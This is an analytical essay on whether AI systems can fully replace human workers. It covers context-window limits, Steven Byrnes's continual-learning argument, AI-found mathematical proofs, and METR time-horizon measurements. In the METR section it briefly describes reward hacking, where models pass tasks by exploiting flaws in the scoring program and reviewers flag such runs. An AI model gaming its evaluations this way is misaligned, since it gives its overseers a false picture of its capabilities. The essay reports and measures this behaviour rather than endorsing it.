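But she has forgotten most of those words and doesn't need them. If she wrote a hundred words each working day about what mattered, thirty years of notes would come to about 880,000 tokens and fit into GPT-6 Astra's window. It would be hard, though, to know each day which hundred words would matter later. She realized that pipes from one foundry fail early when she thought back over a dozen repairs. At the first repair, she had no reason to write down the foundry's name.

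### From a bounded window to bounded work

The argument that the window limits what work a model can do has three premises.

1. Apart from what its weights contain, a model can use only what is in its window.
2. Some jobs depend on more information than any window holds.
3. Information outside the window is lost to the model.

If all three premises are true, a model can't do such jobs as well as a person who remembers the relevant parts. The first is correct. The second is plausible for a whole career, though a single decision rarely requires everything the person has read. The third is false for AI systems, because software can save text and retrieve it later. There are several ways to do this, but all of them can lose information.

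One way to work with more material than the context window can hold is to search stored documents, usually by splitting them into passages and putting those most likely to answer the question into the window. This works well when a single passage contains the answer, such as the date a water main last burst. It works less well when the answer depends on details in many documents, none of which looks relevant on its own. Dotson adds that a company that selects its data for the questions it expects will lack what it needs for others.

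*0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reports a test of an alternative, a model sold by 0G Labs that can draw on up to 120 million tokens of built-in memory. That is enough for almost nine of the engineer's thirty years. The model beat Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which all used the same conventional search, on seven of ten memory tests. Against two other models, its lead was widest on a test that requires connecting two to four separate facts. The company ran the comparison itself, and the competing models might have done better with a search system that let them search repeatedly and change the query after each result. Even then, a model would have to identify the foundry as a possibility before it could search for it.

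Summaries save space by replacing old text with a shorter version, and Anthropic recommends them for long conversations. Shortening the context can also improve a model's work. *FronTalk* (2026) had models build web pages over many rounds of feedback, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better when the researchers reduced its context, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It still did considerably worse than when it worked in a single round. But a summary omits whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote it. If the model later summarises the summary, it can't recover those details, and any mistake may carry over.

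A model can also keep notes in a file and reread them in later sessions. This should be especially useful for tracking changes. If a note lists the current position of every valve, the model can look up a position instead of working through thirty years of work orders. The model then only has to recall the state rather than track it, and recall held up better at longer lengths in *LEAPS*. But one wrong or outdated note can cause errors in every later session. Anthropic offers a tool for such notes, but its guide gives no figures for how much information they preserve. People's files have the same weakness, though a colleague may remember what the file leaves out.

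Several models can also divide the reading. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, 410 copies could read the engineer's thirty-year archive once for about $1,600. If each copy wrote a 2,000-token report, all the reports would fit in the window of one coordinating model. Google already advertises that Gemini 4 Neon can coordinate smaller models in this way. But the reports would probably miss patterns spread thinly across the archive. If a dozen foundry repairs were scattered over the thirty years, most copies would find none and few would find more than one. A copy that found only one burst pipe would have no reason to mention the foundry in its report.

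The coordinating model could have every copy list each repair with the pipe's age, soil and maker, then use a program to look for patterns. If the repair cards name the makers, the system might find the foundry problem much sooner than the engineer did. A person or model would still have to identify the maker as something to record.

The size of the window is therefore a limit of present systems, and leading models' windows have grown about 500-fold since GPT-3. With full attention, a window of 410 million tokens would require about 168,000 times as many comparisons as a window of one million, but developers can use sparse attention instead and keep most of their other methods. A bounded window doesn't rule out human cognitive work in principle either, since people do that work with a working memory of a few items. Choosing what to bring back into the window is a harder problem to solve by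 enlarging it. The engineer's experience guides her choice, often before she has thought of a question to ask, and it is unclear whether more context could replace that kind of learning.

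## Whether a trained model can build new knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that no context window or set of notes, however long, can replace the learning that turns a fifteen-year-old beginner into a leading expert over twenty years. He thinks people who discuss continual learning worry too much about models losing track of information, such as a customer's address, and too little about whether models can build new knowledge. A note can hold information, but by knowledge he means new ways of understanding a subject, which make further learning possible. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also argues that the field has focused on the wrong problems.

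Byrnes imagines a man from 30,000 BC who receives a database of a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He finds a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser is, and the entry that explains lasers uses other words he doesn't know. He would have to study for years, which would change his brain, before the database became useful to him. Language models can already discuss lasers because pretraining put that knowledge into their weights, but Byrnes's argument concerns ideas missing from the training text.

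### A network that watches another one learn

His main example is a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. For a screen *s* and a possible move *a*, the network estimates the future score, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and after each move it corrects its estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

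Here *r* is the number of points the move earned, *s*′ is the next screen, and the "max" term is the estimate for the best next move. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count a little less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 5, the move earns 1 point, and the estimate for the best next move is 6. With γ at 0.9, a better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so with α at 0.1 the original estimate moves from 5 towards 5.14. Training makes this correction by adjusting the network's weights, which also changes its estimates for other screens. The network starts out playing at random and becomes good after a very large number of corrections, without any examples of expert play.

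Suppose a second network, of the kind used for language models, is trained to predict each move the deep Q-network makes over a million steps of learning, and its weights are then fixed. Byrnes accepts that this imitator could play about as well as the deep Q-network did during those steps. He denies that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data. The deep Q-network can improve that much because its weights keep changing. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary computations it performs on its context.

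An ideal imitator that could try every possible program would discover the correction rule and keep applying it, but real training only finds the fixed network that comes closest. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it and let its weights change, and that a system that does this is no longer imitating a learner.

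1. To build a new field of knowledge, people go through a very long series of changes in the brain, in which later changes depend on earlier ones.
2. A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so whatever it learns then has to come from its context.
3. Computation on the context can reproduce only a small part of such a series.

Byrnes applies this to Amodei's phrase for future AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Human geniuses sealed in a data center for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in, would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would not, even with enormous context windows. He is much less sure that the models would fall short of people if both had only a minute, because people can't build much new knowledge in a minute either.

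Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent a system with real continual learning eventually. He also doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help, but he treats that as a separate question. His argument therefore supports a limit only on methods that keep a model's weights fixed.

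### Learning within the context

Amodei has suggested that longer context might be enough by itself. Models do learn something from their context. A model can correctly use a word that a user has just invented and explained, and OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in the text.

Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that learning within the context can amount to real training on a small scale. On simple problems such as fitting a line to points, one attention layer can do the same arithmetic as one step of training. A model with a hundred layers could then do about a hundred steps while processing a token. This is evidence against the claim that learning within the context is only retrieval, but Byrnes cites the result himself, because a hundred steps is far fewer than a million.

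The number of layers matters because information moves through the network in one direction. A late layer's results for one token can reach the early layers for the next token only through the text the model writes. To show why this might limit understanding, Byrnes proposes an experiment in which researchers train a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. He predicts that the model would fail however long it reasoned in writing, because it would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks.

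One reply is that a model could write notes in terms it already understands, and reinforcement learning could reward the notes that help. For example, it could describe a matrix as a recipe for turning one list of numbers into another, which requires no linear algebra to understand. Byrnes answers that good textbooks already contain such explanations. They do, but a textbook's author doesn't know which explanation will work for a particular reader, whereas a model can try several and keep the best. The reply is convincing for a few new concepts but less so for fifty that build on one another, because the model has to work through them all again for each token it writes, while a person who has learned the earlier ones can take them for granted.

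In 2022, Laskin and colleagues reported training a network on records of other programs learning many related tasks, a method called algorithm distillation. The network then improved at new tasks of the same kind with its weights fixed. This looks like a direct counterexample, but Byrnes thinks the network may have learned the tasks rather than how to learn. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat the last opponent in a video game may need only two, because the friend has already found the weak spot. Byrnes suggests ending the training records before the original programs become good at their tasks, then checking whether the network overtakes them. He knows of no paper in this line of research where that has happened. A clear success, even on a simple game, would be strong evidence against his view.

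### Writing experience into the weights

If Byrnes is right about fixed weights, the obvious remedy is to let them change, but a network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on new material adjusts them only to reduce the error on that material. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more. The brain largely avoids the problem by storing new memories separately in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

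Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If *W* is a table of weights, the model uses *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are good for changing a recipe but would hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

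Training even a small addition takes time. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to read a document and produce the additional weights without a training run for each document. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. This weakens the claim that experience can't get into the weights quickly. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning, though, and his distinction between information and knowledge explains why. A model might repeat everything in a textbook on a new field and still be unable to solve a problem that the textbook doesn't cover.

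Google has gone further by changing the network's design. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, gives the network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model forget a little less. He thinks human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve, which nobody has demonstrated.

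AI companies already provide a slow substitute for a model that learns from use. They collect complaints and failures, use them to train the next model, and release it some months later. The product improves this way even though each model stays fixed. This works for faults that many users share, but does little for a single insurance office whose internal practices never reach the company's training data.

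### Workers who get better at the job

Patel has cases like that office in mind when he argues that the lack of continual learning makes AI systems much less useful than their test scores suggest. In a June 2025 blog post, he called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When one makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by playing, listening and adjusting.

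In December 2025 Patel restated the argument in terms of cost. Developers can train a model for almost any skill if they build exercises and rewards for it, but jobs require many small skills that vary by company and from week to week. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training program for each one. A new employee may start out worse than the model but be better after six months.

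This is a stronger objection to full replacement than the sealed data center, because nearly every job involves learning and few involve founding a science. Yet much of what people learn at work is information in Byrnes's sense. The new employee learns that one broker always understates flood damage and that her manager reads only the first page of a report. An AI system could keep both facts in a file. Skill is harder to record in a file. For example, she may learn to sense from the wording of a claim that something is wrong, but be unable to explain how she does it. Patel's argument is strongest where the skill is hard to describe and too specific to one workplace to appear in training data.

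Some observers think the gap will close without a new method. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from people who learn on the job. If he is right, employers won't care whether the learning is real in Byrnes's sense. A fair test would give an AI system and a new employee in the same office the same access to notes and colleagues, then compare how much each improves over a year.

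### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning on a smaller scale. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to learn the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's models.

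On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Part of the improvement over the 0.50% from March came from this software rather than from the model itself. The higher score still matters for full replacement, because an employer would use whatever software worked best.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but it is weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument. Even when a game's rules are new, its keys, obstacles and goals are familiar kinds of things, and working out one game doesn't take years of learning in which each idea depends on the last.

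### Proofs that nobody had found

Research mathematics is a harder test of novelty, provided the answers are new. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, pointed out that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

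OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes proofs that an early version of Astra had found by August 2026, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The model deserves less credit for those two, but mathematicians also build on recent papers, and nobody had used these papers to finish the proofs before.

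On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. If so, the model relied on what its weights already contained and a few hours of reasoning, rather than on knowledge built up over months of work.

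The results have not been fully checked. Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can verify every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results have formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI has kept adding them. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would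 show the limits of its ability more clearly.

A Lean check confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this is the statement people care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

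The most famous and best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. It is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library ran several independent checkers and certified both the proof and the statement a day later.

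### Old ideas and new ones

It is harder to establish whether these proofs contain new concepts than whether they are correct. OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the proof draws on many things people had toyed with but had not managed to put together. OpenAI's model also built on earlier work, techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, when it proved that Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half of the problem,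 for which nobody has laid such foundations, is still far from a solution.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Of the two, only a new connection between known areas would fit Byrnes's view of language models.

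The known facts about the proof don't settle which it is. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he hasn't yet mastered them. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory of human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), though the same would be true of almost any human proof.

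The length of the code doesn't indicate how many new ideas it contains. Anthropic's models wrote about 13 million lines to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, but the proof's central ideas were decades old. In early December, the Fields Medal winner James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

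The proofs refute the simpler claim that language models can only repeat what is in their training data, but Byrnes never made that claim. He thinks a mind can combine familiar ideas in new ways without learning anything, just as anyone can picture a pink microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits. He also points out that AI systems use Lean to check whether a proof works, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without it. On the evidence so far, the proofs that mathematicians have been able to analyze don't contradict his argument.

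This defence makes his argument less important for the question of full replacement. If combining known ideas is enough to solve problems that experts couldn't solve for decades, it may be enough for most of what lawyers, engineers and managers do, since very few of them ever need a concept that isn't already in a book. That success might not carry over as easily to work that a program can't check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

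The Riemann proof could still be direct evidence against Byrnes's view. Mathematicians may find that Claude introduced a large set of new concepts early in the work and then reasoned fluently with them. If Anthropic didn't retrain the model along the way, Claude would have done this using only its context and notes, though Byrnes says it requires changing the weights. The linear algebra experiment would be a cleaner test because researchers would know which concepts were missing from the training data. It would also be expensive, because they would have to remove everything that depends on linear algebra, including much of modern physics, statistics and computer science, and then train a capable model on what was left.

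## How reliably AI systems finish long pieces of work

One argument against full replacement starts from the fact that longer work gives a system more chances to make small mistakes, which can make it fail even if it knows everything the job requires. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it has a *pⁿ* chance of getting *n* steps right in a row. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time.

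1. A long project has many steps, and one wrong step ruins it.
2. An AI system has some chance of error at every step, however the other steps went.
3. Nobody finds and repairs the errors along the way.

If all three premises are true, any AI system will nearly always fail at a long enough project, however low its error rate. But people can also make a mistake at any step, and they finish projects that take decades, so at least one of the premises must be false for them.

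AI systems can check their work, as people do. If a system makes errors in 1% of steps, but catches nine out of ten and redoes those steps correctly, its error rate per step falls to about 0.1%. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error then rises from 37% to 90%. Checking helps much less when the check has the same fault as the work. A model that has misread a client's brief, for example, will probably approve a design based on that misreading, whereas running a program that crashes will reveal the problem.

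The formula also fails when errors have a common cause. A system that completely misunderstands one project in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes 99% of its projects rather than the 37% given by the formula.

An engineer who plans a city's pipe replacements might make 200 decisions a year, or 6,000 in thirty years. If she were right 99.9% of the time, she would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of making no mistakes, but she would make only about six on average. Most would not ruin the programme. Replacing a sound pipe ten years early wastes money, but she can still correct next year's list. A wrong unit in the pipe register is more serious because it distorts every later ranking until somebody notices. An AI system doing her job wouldn't need a perfect record either, but it would have to catch the errors that affect later decisions.

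### How METR measures long tasks

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so researchers measure how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

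METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that people typically make about four attempts per task, but that METR lacked valid times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those instead.

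Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Training can encourage this behavior, known as reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. A model's horizon is longer if flagged runs count as successes rather than failures, and the difference is large if many of its runs on long tasks involve cheating.

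METR published the figures in the table's first five rows in January (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so its current values differ somewhat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
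| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8 hours 30 minutes to 55 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 came between the last two, at about 12 hours. The essay *i underestimated ai capabilities again* compares that figure with its author's forecast from a month earlier that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached half of that by February, though the author doesn't take the number literally.

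In January, METR calculated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold for one that doubles every 89 days. Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks. When METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with the current 228, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed.

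Doubling the length of task that AI systems can finish is a bigger achievement at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

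METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update in November, addressed the shortage of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

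### A half-life for AI systems

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple version of accumulating error fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. Suppose a model runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. A task twice as long has the square of the success rate, so a model that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks.

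The model predicts that a system's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because three tasks in a row at 80% each have a combined chance of success of 0.8³, or about 51%. The exact ratio is log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. That should have given it an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times its 50% horizon. It failed far more short tasks than one would expect from a model that did so well on long ones.

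By then, Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis that uses the formula *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. The risk would fall if most failures came from misunderstanding the task at the start, since a system that gets past the opening has probably understood it. Even so, a *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, and Ord was puzzled that the estimate for Opus 4.5 was so similar to those for other models. He suspects that the data for any one model are too noisy to explain the discrepancy.

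Another explanation is that the risk of failure stays constant during each task, but some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of every length and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The rate drops steeply and then levels off because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant risks could produce any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 0.09, well below that limit.

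METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks of similar length differ in how hard they are for the model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded twice in a row on only a quarter of them.

Zhao uses such repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task. For five leading models on METR's older tasks, repeated runs had the same outcome too often for the risk to be level or falling, which would mean that it rises. But the test relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a short task behaves like the beginning of a long one. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The runs could also agree so often just because the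 time a person needs is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a model. Researchers would have to vary the length of the same task to tell which explanation is right.

The disagreement matters most for work that must be highly reliable. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant risk of failure implies that it completes 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. If *k* is 0.6 instead, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

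People also fail at many of these tasks. On a METR graph that Ord discusses, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. If their risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it, but the correction strengthens his point.) He suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but he also notes that the graph combines people of different ability, which would slow the decline in the same way as combining easy and hard tasks.

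### Complete projects

METR's tasks are mostly software exercises that a program can score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses whole freelance projects. The best system's success rate on them has since risen from 2.5% to 15.8%.

A modest improvement at each step could account for that rise. If every commission had 100 steps and a client rejected the work after one mistake, a 2.5% success rate would mean 96.4% accuracy per step, and 15.8% would mean 98.2%. Halving the error rate would therefore multiply the number of accepted commissions by six. Reaching 90% acceptance would require cutting errors by another factor of 17. Real commissions don't have 100 equally important steps, but the calculation shows how the score on a strict test can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. This explanation also fits the finding that adding a second model as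 a critic improved the results, since a critic removes errors before the client sees them.

Models do better on *GDPval*, whose tasks are about a quarter as long on average. OpenAI based them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that scores rose roughly linearly over time, which can be consistent with METR's exponential trend. On METR's curve with *b* at 1, doubling a model's horizon from 3.5 hours to 7 and then to 14 would raise its success rate on seven-hour tasks in equal steps, from 33% to 50% to 67%.

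OpenAI also found that models scored better when the task description gave more context. In most jobs, finding that context is part of the work.

Long projects can fail because of bad decisions as well as small slips. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did the engineering competently but showed poor judgement about the research, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected the agents' results. Redoing each step more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the agents had chosen many of the steps badly.

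AI companies also measure how much of their own research their systems can do. These figures are self-reported, and the companies benefit when their products look capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

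These numbers are also evidence against a constant risk of failure per unit of time. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so with a constant risk the October success rate would fall from 46% in the shorter group to about 21% (0.46 squared) in the longer one. The actual rate was 35%, though the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

The success rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had estimated in May that the best model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's tests greatly overstate how long a task AI systems can complete in real work, and that the gap is growing. The overstatement is well supported for OpenAI, but whether the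 gap is growing depends on the success rate one chooses. The essay finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew slowly from June to October. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that lower success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, if the tasks stayed comparable.

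Systems that fail this often can still be very useful when people choose the tasks and check the results. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

Anthropic has set a threshold for its research at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as before. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes its findings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible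 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. Both estimates concern abilities that are easy to measure.

Outside researchers can't fully check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if research has doubled in speed, that is far from full replacement. If AI did half of all the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the work would take half the time, but every project would still need people.

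### From a test task to a job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people widely share METR's results online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the inference that AI with an eight-hour time horizon can automate eight-hour jobs.

METR bases its time estimates on people who are new to the task. Someone who already knows a company's software may need an hour for a change that takes a newcomer a day, so an eight-hour horizon can correspond to much less than a day's work by an experienced employee. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between fields.

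Unlike most work, the tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and they don't require negotiating with colleagues. When METR had people judge the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, the systems did substantially worse. For example, a program can pass every test but be too poorly documented for anyone else to maintain.

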